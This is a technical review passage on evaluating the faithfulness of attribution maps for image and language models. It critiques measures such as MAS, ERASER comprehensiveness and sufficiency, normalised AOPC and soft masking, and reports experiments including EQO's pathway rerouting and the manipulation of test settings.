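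A concentrated map may be right if the evidence is in one place, but MAS also rewards unjustified concentration, as in the example with redundant patches. Suppose again that either patch 1 or patch 2 is enough for a score of 1 and the other two do nothing. One map gives the two useful patches equal credit, and the other gives nearly all the credit to patch 1.

| Map | MAS insertion | MAS deletion before clipping | MAS deletion after clipping |
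|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 0.90, 0.10, 0, 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.375 |

The second, lopsided map scores higher on insertion, although patches 1 and 2 have identical roles. Before clipping, the deletion score cancels this advantage, and insertion minus deletion is 0.25 for both maps. But deleting patch 1 leaves the model's score at 1, so the penalty pushes the curve above 1, and clipping removes the excess. After clipping, the difference is 0.375 for the equal map and 0.475 for the lopsided one.

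This makes some recent results hard to interpret. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) proposes a new version of Integrated Gradients and tests it on six ImageNet networks. The method improves MAS most clearly, while its AUCs and infidelity are only competitive with those of other methods. The MAS gain could come from better-proportioned scores or from more concentrated ones.

### Tests of MAS

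Walker and colleagues argue that a good measure should be sensitive to changes in the map, consistent across images and stable when the replacement value changes. They tested all three properties with a ResNet101 and a vision transformer, on ImageNet photographs and RESISC45 satellite images. The table compares ordinary insertion with MAS insertion for the ResNet101. Higher is better in every row, and the measures of change are relative to the original AUC.

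| Test | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, MAS | Satellite, ordinary | Satellite, MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change after adding a constant | 0 | 20.41 | 0 | 25.08 |
| Change after adding noise | 14.17 | 14.65 | 1.51 | 11.60 |
| Consistency across images | 0.479 | 0.634 | 0.015 | 0.158 |
| Stability with random replacement values | 0.495 | 0.554 | 0.056 | 0.160 |

For the first two rows, they took the maps of 1,000 images per dataset and added either a constant, up to half the map's maximum, or a little random noise. Adding a constant could only affect MAS, because it changes the shares that MAS uses but not the order, which is all the ordinary AUC uses. With noise, the two insertion measures were almost equally sensitive on ImageNet, but MAS was much more sensitive on the satellite images.

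The test also measures sensitivity rather than accuracy, because it counts any change as good, whether the score rises or falls. Walker and colleagues add that their curves show MAS scores falling for the altered maps, but they assume that these maps are worse. Adding a constant can improve a map. For example, adding 0.2 to every score in Map B raises its MAS insertion score from 0.51 to 0.63, because the map's scores for patches 2, 3 and 4 were too low.

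They used Krippendorff's alpha to test how consistently each measure ranked three methods across 5,000 images. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. MAS was clearly more consistent than ordinary insertion, but its alpha on satellite images was still very low, at 0.158.

On ImageNet, you can get part of the gain without using magnitudes. For the ResNet101, subtracting the ordinary deletion AUC from the ordinary insertion AUC gave a consistency of 0.657, higher than that of MAS insertion. The same subtraction with MAS gave 0.715. Magnitudes made more difference for the vision transformer, where using MAS in the subtraction raised consistency from 0.448 to 0.650.

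A measure can also be consistently wrong. Walker and colleagues deliberately chose methods whose maps look very different. For the ResNet101, they used plain gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients, and Guided Backpropagation, which MAS consistently ranked in that order from worst to best. This is also roughly the order from the noisiest map to the cleanest. A measure that scored maps only on how clean they look would probably be very consistent too.

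The stability test has a similar flaw. It compares each measure's rankings under the standard replacement with its rankings under random values or the dataset's mean colour. MAS was more stable than the ordinary tests in all 24 comparisons. But D depends only on the map, so changing the replacement value doesn't affect it. Including such a term tends to stabilise the rankings whether or not it measures faithfulness. Some of the instability is also legitimate, because a new replacement value can change which map is correct, as in the earlier linear model with two features.

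### Guided Backpropagation and the randomisation check

The high rank that MAS gives Guided Backpropagation is a reason to doubt the measure, because Guided Backpropagation failed a well-known check. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, from the top layer down, and recomputed the maps. A map that explains what the network has learned should change when those weights are replaced.

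Randomising layers changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps, but the Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same however many layers the team randomised. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. When the team trained networks on shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of each handwritten digit as positive evidence.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) attributes the similar maps to the images instead. If a picture contains only a digit, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, so similar maps are weak evidence about the method. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the two networks' maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation marked only the espresso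 with the trained network, but marked both objects with an untrained one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the randomisation check can favour noisy methods, because one common measure of similarity between maps gives unrelated random noise the best possible result. They also point out that randomising the top layers leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on it before or after randomisation, so a faithful map should give it a low score both times.

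These replies make the failed check much weaker evidence against Guided Backpropagation, but they don't show that it deserves the top rank MAS gives it. Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation beat gradients and Integrated Gradients in an occlusion test. Yeh and colleagues found the same on ImageNet using their infidelity measure, but on handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it did no better than gradients. Both experiments also run the model on altered images. In Hooker and colleagues' retraining tests, Guided Backpropagation almost always did worse than a random ranking.

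Whatever the explanation for the unchanged maps, a high MAS score for one of them is not evidence that the map depends on what the network learned. If randomising the weights leaves a map the same, its score on the trained network also stays the same.

### The altered images are still there

Sparsity and entropy are computed from the map alone. All the other measures in this section run the model on inputs with features removed or changed, so the objection about unnatural images applies to them too, as Gomez and colleagues acknowledge for their two correlations. Infidelity can use very small changes, which may keep the input closer to normal, but then maps score well for showing how sensitive the model is to each feature rather than how much each feature contributes.

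Measures that use the size of the attribution scores may be even more vulnerable to unnatural inputs than an ordinary deletion test, because they need the drops in the model's output on altered images to be the right size as well as to put the maps in the right order.

Suppose the four patches still contribute 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, but the first black patch disrupts the network so much that the network's score falls to 0.10. The other three patches lower it to 0.05, 0.01 and 0. The three maps then score as follows.

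| Map | Deletion AUC | Deletion Correlation | MAS deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.165 | 0.87 | 0.3125 |
| B | 0.165 | 1.00 | 0.1925 |
| C | 0.165 | 0.80 | 0.4750 |

The ordinary AUC still gives the maps the same value. Both magnitude measures now rank Map B first, because it gives nearly all the credit to patch 1, which matches the sharp drop in the model's output that the black patch caused.

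## Do the objections hold for text and language models?

Both objections also apply to text. A test can delete a word without putting anything in its place, whereas a deleted pixel needs a replacement colour, but the text that remains is often unlike anything in the model's training data. The usual scores for text also use even less of an attribution map than a deletion AUC does.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed the two standard scores as part of a benchmark of seven text datasets. An explanation here is a rationale, a set of words r from the text x, usually those with the highest attribution scores. If f is the model's probability for its original prediction, then

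comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is a deletion test for words, where higher is better, and sufficiency is an insertion test, where lower is better. Suppose a classifier gives the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and the rationale is the word "superb". If the probability is 0.35 without that word and 0.97 for that word alone, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.97 = −0.07.

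Researchers usually average each score over several sizes of rationale, such as the top 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words. At each size, the test depends only on which words are included, so their order and the sizes of their attributions make no difference. DeYoung and colleagues said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question, and they offered these scores as a starting point.

The shortened texts are often unnatural. In the example, one test gives the classifier a sentence missing its last word, and the other gives it a one-word review. A long document that has lost 95% of its words will almost never read normally. Some deletions do leave ordinary text, such as removing "not" from "The film is not good", which leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning.

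### Scores that depend on the random seed

Hase and colleagues think that explanations should reflect what a model learned from its data. Scores on unfamiliar inputs may instead reflect the model's prior, meaning the tendencies that come from its design and settings, or the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Hase and colleagues therefore call these scores "socially misaligned", a term Jacovi and Goldberg coined for an explanation that conveys a different kind of information from what people expect.

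Their example uses BERT, a language model that researchers often fine-tune (train further) for classification. Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, and a test removes a word by replacing it with BERT's mask token, a special symbol for a hidden word. Every removal then produces the same input, a lone mask token, which never appeared in the fine-tuning data. If "superb" scores 0.95 and one training run happens to give the mask token 0.50, the word's importance is 0.45. If another run gives the mask token 0.90, the importance is 0.05, although the two models may have learned the same thing about "superb".

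To find out which kinds of removal are most unfamiliar to a model, Hase and colleagues trained classifiers from ten random seeds on each of two tasks. One was SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and the other was SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive. They removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the words in five ways:

- deleting the words, which shortens the text
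- replacing each word with the mask token
- replacing each word's vector, the list of numbers that represents it, with zeros
- attention masking, as with image patches
- filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model and averaging the predictions over ten fills

Researchers took a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the inputs were less unfamiliar to the model. The mask token and attention masking did best. For BERT on SST-2, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with the mask token. Accuracy with plausible fills, the most natural-looking option, was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best method.

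Plausible fills did poorly partly because of how the experiment was set up. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues removed ten different random sets of words from each text and took the majority prediction, but they used only one set for the fills because generating them takes much more computation. A majority vote over ten sets draws on more of the text, so it should be more accurate even if the individual inputs are equally unfamiliar.

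### Training on texts with missing words

Hase and colleagues' remedy resembles Brocki and Chung's training of image models on masked pictures. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words. They argue that the label can stay the same even when the missing words determined it, because the model can detect the gaps and learn to make an appropriately uncertain prediction from the words that remain.

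The training improved accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the removal methods it was tried with. Accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The next table shows how the training changed the scores of explanations on SNLI, in percentage points. The Anchors method looks for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction. The last row shows the best of about 1,000 random sets of words.

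| Explanation | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, with gaps | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| Best random set | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |

Anchors beats LIME on sufficiency with ordinary training but loses to it after training with gaps. Training with gaps also worsens most scores, though it improves those of Integrated Gradients. Hase and colleagues think unfamiliar inputs make high scores easier to reach, because they make it easier to find a set of words that sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1. They consider it a mistake to prefer the ordinarily trained model just because its explanations score better.

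This is good evidence that training affects the scores, but it doesn't show directly that the new scores are less arbitrary. That would require comparing the same explanation's scores across seeds, before and after the change in training. Hase and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the influence of the seed disappears. The gaps used in training are also random, as in Brocki and Chung's training, unlike those in a test. Hase and colleagues briefly tried training on gaps from real explanations, but this took far more computation and sometimes left the scores close to those of ordinary models.

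### Comparing scores between models

The table compares scores from two different models, which may also mislead because the best possible score varies from model to model. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) lists the study by Hase and colleagues among eleven whose comparisons between models may mislead for this reason.

Their example uses two linear models with four words each. Both models output 1 for the full text, but the second relies mainly on one word. The table shows comprehensiveness averaged over all four removal steps. The column for a map that swaps the top two words is an addition to their example.

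| Contributions of the words | Correct order | Top two swapped | Worst order | Top two swapped, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.90 | 0.775 | 0.35 | 0.77 |

A perfect map scores 0.75 on the first model and 0.90 on the second, only because the second uses fewer words. Interactions between words also change the limits. The best possible comprehensiveness is 0.6 for a model in which either word of a pair is enough and 0.925 for one that needs both words of each pair.

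Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score between the lowest and highest that any order of words could achieve:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

This corrects the comparison in the last column. Swapping words worth 0.7 and 0.2 is a worse mistake than swapping words worth 0.4 and 0.3, but it looks less serious in the raw scores.

The limits vary widely in real classifiers too. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on twelve models and five datasets. Normalising barely changed the ranking of the methods, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 between the raw and normalised results, but it sometimes changed the ranking of the models substantially, with correlations of 0.25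 to 1.00. Anyone comparing methods on a single model can therefore usually skip normalising.

Hase and colleagues tried every set of words in 500 short SST-2 sentences to find the best possible comprehensiveness. It was 56.3 points with ordinary training and 49.3 after training with gaps. LIME scored 52.4 and 45.8, which is 93% of the maximum in both cases. Its raw score therefore fell by almost seven points because the maximum was lower, and the drop is little evidence about the quality of its explanations.

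Finding the limits exactly requires trying every order of the words, which is possible only for very short texts. For longer ones, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds up orders word by word and keeps only the best few at each step. The search took about a minute for a text of 100 words and ten minutes for one of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), but for models trained on one dataset of news articles, it had to keep 200 times as many orders at each step.

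Normalising doesn't make the inputs more natural. It could even make the problem worse, because the search for the highest score selects the removals that lower the model's confidence fastest. If some of them lower it only because they make the input unnatural, the highest score will be too high and a faithful map will look worse than it is.

### Masking words in proportion to their scores

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, address the rank-only objection. In their illustration, two maps choose the same top two words, "like" and "movie", but give them different scores. The standard tests can't distinguish the two maps, so Zhao and Aletras replace all-or-nothing removal with soft masking, which sets random elements of each word's vector to zero. If a(i) is the attribution score of word i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, each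 element survives with probability

- a(i) for soft sufficiency, which keeps more of the important words
- 1 − a(i) for soft comprehensiveness, which removes more of them

Let D be the drop in the model's confidence on the masked text and D₀ the drop when every vector is zero, with any rise counted as no drop. Their formulas then simplify to

soft comprehensiveness = D/D₀

soft sufficiency = 1 − D/D₀

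Each score uses the D from its own masked text, and higher is now better for both.

Zhao and Aletras compared the soft and standard scores by measuring how often a real method's explanation scored better than a random one. From the standard to the soft scores, the share rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency, but chance alone would give 0.5, ignoring ties. On news articles, the share was 0.649 for soft comprehensiveness but only 0.294 for soft sufficiency.

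They also expect soft masking to produce inputs that are less unfamiliar to the model, because it rarely removes a word completely. It resembles dropout, a common training technique that switches off random elements of a network. But dropout usually affects a small share of the elements, whereas soft masking can remove most of a word's vector, leaving a vector that doesn't represent any real word.

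Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted the soft scores to models that generate text. Such a model chooses each word from a vocabulary of many thousands, and the probability of any one word is so sensitive that masking often wipes out nearly all of it. They therefore compare the probabilities p(i) and p′(i) of every word in the vocabulary before and after masking, using the Hellinger distance:

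H = √(½ × sum over i of (√p(i) − √p′(i))²)

H is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two distributions have no words in common. It replaces D in the formulas above. In tests on six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, the paper's own attribution method, also called ReAGent, had the best average score in 17 of 18 comparisons. Several established methods did about as well as random scores or worse.

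### Maps that keep more words

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a serious flaw in the soft scores. The average attribution score determines how much of the text remains. A method with generally higher scores therefore keeps more words in the sufficiency test and removes more in the comprehensiveness test, which improves both results whether or not the method picks the right words.

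A map that gives every word a score of 1 gets a perfect score on both tests, even though it doesn't distinguish between any two words. The first test keeps the whole text, so D is 0 and soft sufficiency is 1. The second removes the whole text, so D equals D₀ and soft comprehensiveness is also 1. *Noiser* (2025) adds the two scores to get its final measure of faithfulness, but this doesn't cancel the bias, because a higher average word score raises both.

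Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a map's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/n) × sum over i of a(i)^α = π

For example, the scores 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04 keep 32.5% of the text on average. With α = ½ they become 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, which keep 50%. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

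Huang and Chan used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two open models that generate text one token at a time. The table shows soft sufficiency for some of the methods on IMDb film reviews. The uncorrected results are for Llama. The last column gives each method's places on the two models, better place first. All places are out of the eight methods in the uncorrected test. Value Zeroing measures the effect of blanking one word at a time, and Grad-ELLM, their own method, combines gradients with attention.

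| Method | Words kept | Uncorrected score | Uncorrected place | Corrected places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 1 | 3 and 5 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 2 | 8 and 8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 3 | 4 and 7 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 7 | 1 and 2 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 8 | 1 and 2 |

Random scores came second in the uncorrected test because they kept the most words, but they came last when every method kept the same number of words. Value Zeroing rose from last to first or second. This is strong evidence that uncorrected soft scores can rank methods by how much text each method keeps.

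ReAGent also loses its lead. Averaged over five datasets, its corrected sufficiency beat only random scores on both models, and its corrected comprehensiveness was slightly below random on one model and slightly above it on the other. But Huang and Chan used different models from Zhao and Shan and, to save computation, ran ReAGent with far fewer steps, so the correction may not account for the whole change.

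The correction also loses some information about magnitude. If one map's scores are the squares of another's, they always get the same result, because the choice of α undoes the squaring. Halving the scores, however, changes the result. If 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.45, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.1, restoring an average of 0.5 gives about 0.69, 0.57, 0.41 and 0.34, a much flatter map. The result therefore still depends on how the software initially scales a method's scores.

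Grad-ELLM had the highest average corrected comprehensiveness on both smaller models and on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but this is weaker support for the method than it seems. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan chose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines by checking which number scored best on these same measures. On one of the smaller models, it would also have come fourth without BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions on which all nine methods scored between 1.56 and 2.40. A score above 1 means that masking part of the text changed the prediction more than blanking all of it. This can happen if the blank text produces nearly the same answer as the full text, which makes the denominator very small.

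Most methods beat random scores only when the sufficiency test kept, or the comprehensiveness test removed, more than about half of the text. Huang and Chan suggest that the task may need more context, or that the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Another possibility for sufficiency is that a text with most of its words blanked is too unfamiliar for the model to use the remaining words. As written, their formula uses a single random draw to keep a word's whole vector or set it to zero, so each masked text is as unnatural as in an ordinary removal test. They acknowledge that the altered texts may still differ from natural ones.

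### A language model trained with words missing

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, go furthest in training models on inputs with missing words. They argue that most explanation methods are unreliable because models aren't trained to respond meaningfully to the changes those methods make. In their view, faithful attribution depends on conditions that developers build into training, including a learned response to missing words.

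Their team at Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. Such models learn by reconstructing text in which each token has been masked with probability t, where t varies from 0 (nothing hidden) to 1 (everything hidden). The model therefore learns that a mask means there is no information at that position. Steerling-8B attributes its output to input tokens by comparing them with the mask, and Madsen and colleagues describe the resulting inputs as in-distribution by construction. In the single-word example of Hase and colleagues, the prediction for a lone mask token would then come from training and not just from the prior or the seed.

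The claim is reasonable, but a pattern of gaps that can occur in training may still occur rarely or never. A text of 100 tokens has about 10³⁰ possible patterns, so the model still has to generalise to nearly all of them.

Steerling-8B also routes its predictions through more than 33,000 concepts that people can understand, such as topics, and can trace an output to related training data. The team trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments, adding the concepts carried a small penalty that did not grow with scale.

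These results show that such a model can be competitive, which answers a common objection to building interpretability into training. They provide less evidence about whether its input attributions are faithful, because the interpretability measures that improved with scale were measures of the concepts, such as how accurately the model predicts them and how much of its output passes through them.

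Like Brocki and Chung's training, this approach can't help an auditor whose model is already trained. GPT-2, for example, has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues had to replace missing words with its end-of-text token.

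## Can a method score well without explaining the model?

Most attribution methods were not designed to optimise the AUC, but a newer group optimises it directly. Their maps show what kind of map scores well when the AUC is the only objective.

### Training a network on the AUC

Møller and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, which reads the classifier's internal representations and outputs an attribution map. A photograph has about 50,000 pixels, so computing a full insertion curve at every training step would take too long. They use a shortcut:

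1. Let the second network produce a map for a training image.
2. Draw a number k at random, between 1 and the number of pixels.
3. Keep the map's top k pixels and replace the rest with zeros, a blurred copy or noise.
4. Record the classifier's probability for the class it predicted from the intact image.
5. Adjust the second network to raise that probability.

Every k is equally likely, so the expected probability is the average of the insertion curve, which is the AUC. In the four-patch model from the first section, the correct map gives a probability of 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 or 1, depending on k. The average is 0.8125, which is the insertion AUC computed without the trapezoidal rule.

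To get a usable gradient for step 5, Møller and colleagues add random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the scores before sorting them. This makes the selection a random draw of k pixels, in which each pixel's chance of being drawn first is the softmax of its score. A pixel that scores 1 higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn first. The classifier still receives an all-or-nothing mask, but the training step computes its gradient from a smooth version.

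Ra-NEM was trained on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested on 1,000 others. The table gives the insertion AUC minus the deletion AUC. NEMt is an earlier method that also trains a second network but marks a set of important pixels instead of ranking them all.

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method | Ra-NEM's place out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) | 1 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) | 1 |
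| ViT (eight methods) | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) | 1 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) | 5 |

Even a method trained for the score doesn't always get the best score. Møller and colleagues suggest this is because Ra-NEM predicts each map in a single pass, without testing it on the classifier. The same design makes it about 3,000 times as fast as RISE. Its lead on the ResNet50 is probably smaller than it appears in the table, since five repeat training runs scored between 0.581 and 0.602.

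### Do other measures confirm the gain?

Møller and colleagues also checked Ra-NEM with three other measures, including the share of the image that a test must remove before the predicted class changes. This share was 0.168 for Ra-NEM and 0.242 for RISE on the ResNet50, and 0.212 and 0.438 on the ConvNeXt. But the measure adds little independent evidence, because it is a deletion test that stops early and it sets pixels to zero, one of the three replacements used in training.

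Another check measured how much the maps change when a little noise is added to the image. Ra-NEM's maps changed least on average. Stability is useful, but even a perfectly stable map can be unrelated to the model.

The last was a version of the randomisation check by Adebayo and colleagues. The maps for the randomised classifier had an average rank correlation of only 0.051 with the originals, so Ra-NEM doesn't simply outline the object whatever the classifier does. However, its second network takes the classifier's internal representations as input, and scrambling those would probably scramble the map too, whether or not the original map was faithful.

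A smaller experiment is more persuasive. Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM for the ConvNeXt with noise as the only replacement, and it scored 0.465, almost the same as when trained with all three replacements. The test used zeros and blur, so Ra-NEM had not merely learned to exploit noise, though it could still be exploiting a weakness that all three replacements share.

A high insertion AUC shows that restoring these pixels in this order quickly raises the classifier's score for the class. Concluding that the classifier used the same pixels in the same way on the intact photograph requires assuming that there is no other easy way to raise the score. That assumption may be reasonable for a map that nobody optimised for the test, but optimisation will exploit any such shortcut it can find.

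### The same class by a different route

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, built a method to test that assumption. For each image, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO) optimises five nested masks, which keep between 10% and 90% of the image, to maximise the class's logit. The average of the five masks is the attribution map. In its unconstrained form, EQO does not limit how unusual the network's internal activity may become.

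Zhang and McMillan wanted to know whether EQO's altered images bring back the class through the features that supported the original prediction. If they don't, they call it pathway rerouting. Their test works on channels, the separate feature detectors in a layer of the network:

1. On the intact image, switch off the channel in the last feature block whose loss lowers the class probability most.
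2. Repeat until the probability has fallen to half its original value.
3. Run the insertion test with all of those channels switched off.
4. Divide the resulting AUC by the ordinary insertion AUC.

A ratio near 1 means the map barely depends on the channels that supported the original prediction. The table gives results for 3,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Method | VGG16 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 ratio | ResNet50 insertion | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 ratio |
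|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |
| EQO, unconstrained | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| EQO, constrained | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |

Unconstrained EQO has by far the highest insertion AUC, yet it keeps about 80% of that score when those channels are switched off. Switching off the same number of random channels in the VGG16 left every method's score almost unchanged, so the other methods' scores drop because of the loss of those particular channels.

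EQO also has the worst deletion AUC, a possible warning sign that is hidden when the two tests are combined. On the ResNet50, insertion minus deletion is 0.642 for EQO and 0.424 for Grad-CAM. Because both tests replaced pixels with zeros, this difference is the symmetric relevance gain of Blücher and colleagues, which also ranks EQO above every established method in the study. EQO's maps are scattered fragments. In a sample of 100 photographs, the largest connected piece of the top 20% of pixels contained, on average, only 2.4% of those pixels.

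The ratio is good evidence that a very high insertion AUC can come from an abnormal internal state, but it doesn't prove that the network used different features, because amplifying the usual features would also raise the ratio. Suppose two channels add 3 and 1 to a class's log-odds and a fixed offset subtracts 2. The class probability is 0.88 with both channels and 0.27 without the stronger one, so the ratio is 0.31. If an altered image triples both contributions, the probability is almost 1 with both channels and 0.73 without the stronger one. The ratio rises to 0.73, although the balance between the two features is the same.

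Zhang and McMillan also measured cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of activations with the original and ignores their overall strength. On the VGG16, the similarity was 0.344 for EQO and 0.561 for RISE, which supports real rerouting. On the ResNet50, the figures were 0.592 and 0.654, so amplification may explain more of the result there. Integrated Gradients scored even lower than EQO on both networks, but its ratios were ordinary, so unusual activations alone aren't a sign of rerouting.

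### Drawing a class on a black canvas

In another test, Zhang and McMillan gave EQO a completely black picture and a target class, trying each of the 999 ImageNet classes that the network did not already predict. Across six networks, unconstrained EQO produced the target class in 92.8% to 100% of cases.

A black picture contains no evidence for any class, but the mask can add some. The replacement value was zero on the network's normalised scale, which usually corresponds to the average colour, so a mask can create a grey pattern on the black picture that the network responds to. Petsiuk and colleagues worried that a restored oval might look like a balloon, and here optimisation systematically creates such false evidence. The experiment doesn't show how much of EQO's score on a real photograph comes from these patterns, because there the mask can also use what is in the photograph.

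Their remedy, ClipGrad, removes any part of the gradient that would push an internal activation further from its value on the intact image. The strictest version, in the last row of the table, lowered the black-canvas success rate to about 0.1% and brought the ratios back to the usual range. Its insertion AUC was still higher than that of any established method. Much of EQO's original lead therefore depended on abnormal activations.

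The checks sometimes conflict. One looser version of ClipGrad had an acceptable ratio of 0.424 on the VGG16 but still produced the requested class from 95.2% of black canvases. On a vision transformer, where the test hid patches instead of channels, unconstrained EQO had a ratio of 0.453, compared with 0.467 and 0.462 for two ordinary methods. Zhang and McMillan say their measures can be used to rank methods but not to certify one as faithful.

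The established methods had low ratios on both convolutional networks, so these results give little reason to suspect rerouting in their scores. The risk is greatest for methods that optimise a separate mask for each image. Ra-NEM, which the study did not include, is less able to tailor a mask to a single image, but it is still worth running the same checks on it.

### Choosing the settings to suit the method

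A researcher can also adjust the test instead of the maps. Rankings change with the replacement value, and *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows how to exploit this. It compares layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), plain gradients and Kernel SHAP using a deletion test with 18 settings, which combine three step sizes, three replacements (two kinds of noise, and blur) and whether to normalise the maps. Earlier papers used all of these options, so none would look suspicious.

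On handwritten digits, switching from uniform noise to blur changed which method scored best. With noise, gradients had the best (lowest) score, 20.23, and LRP had the worst, 25.19. With blur, LRP had the best score, 19.31, and gradients scored 22.96. The next table shows a search for settings that favour each method in turn on small chest X-rays.

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Gradients | Kernel SHAP |
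|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (usual settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Gradients | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Any of the three can come first, although gradients and Kernel SHAP are nearly tied in the last two rows. Scores from different rows aren't comparable. The areas appear to be sums over the steps rather than averages, so removing fewer pixels at a time makes them larger. The paper's large reported improvements for single methods, such as LRP's fall from 25.20 to 7.86 on digits, may therefore be partly due to using fewer steps.

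On ImageNet, gradients ranked first under every setting that the search selected, but they had the worst average rank of the three methods over all settings on the same photographs. The search must therefore have missed settings that favour a rival, so its results are weak evidence that manipulation is harder on ImageNet. It could miss those settings because it maximised a difference between scores rather than looking for a setting where the chosen method comes first.

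### Consistency from image to image

Even when nobody is gaming it, a test may give inconsistent results. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) borrowed the distinction between reliability and validity from psychological testing. A measure is reliable if its results are consistent, and valid if it measures what it is meant to. Checking validity would require knowing the correct maps. Reliability is easier to check, and a measure can't be valid unless it is reliable.

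The study used one convolutional network, with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and all 10,000 test images. It evaluated four attribution methods and an edge detector, which ignores the network. The deletion test removed up to 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels, starting with either the most or the least relevant. A separate measure removed one pixel at a time and correlated the drops in confidence with the pixels' scores.

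Each image then gave a ranking of the four methods. The table shows how well these rankings agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Measure | Mean colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most relevant first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Deletion, least relevant first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| One pixel at a time | 0.04 | 0.09 |

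Including the edge detector raised the best result to 0.48, still well below 0.65, a common minimum for reliability. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the rankings on new images will be unpredictable.

That is true of a single image but not necessarily of an average. If one method beats another on 55% of images, the winner on any one image is close to a coin toss, but over 10,000 images 55% is ten standard errors above 50%. Low agreement may also be correct, because different methods may suit different images. The result matters most to people judging a single map, such as a doctor looking at one scan.

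Gradient × Input and SHAP led when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but when the least relevant were removed first, the edge detector was among the best and Gradient × Input came last. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that edge-like maps have an advantage here because they give low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information.

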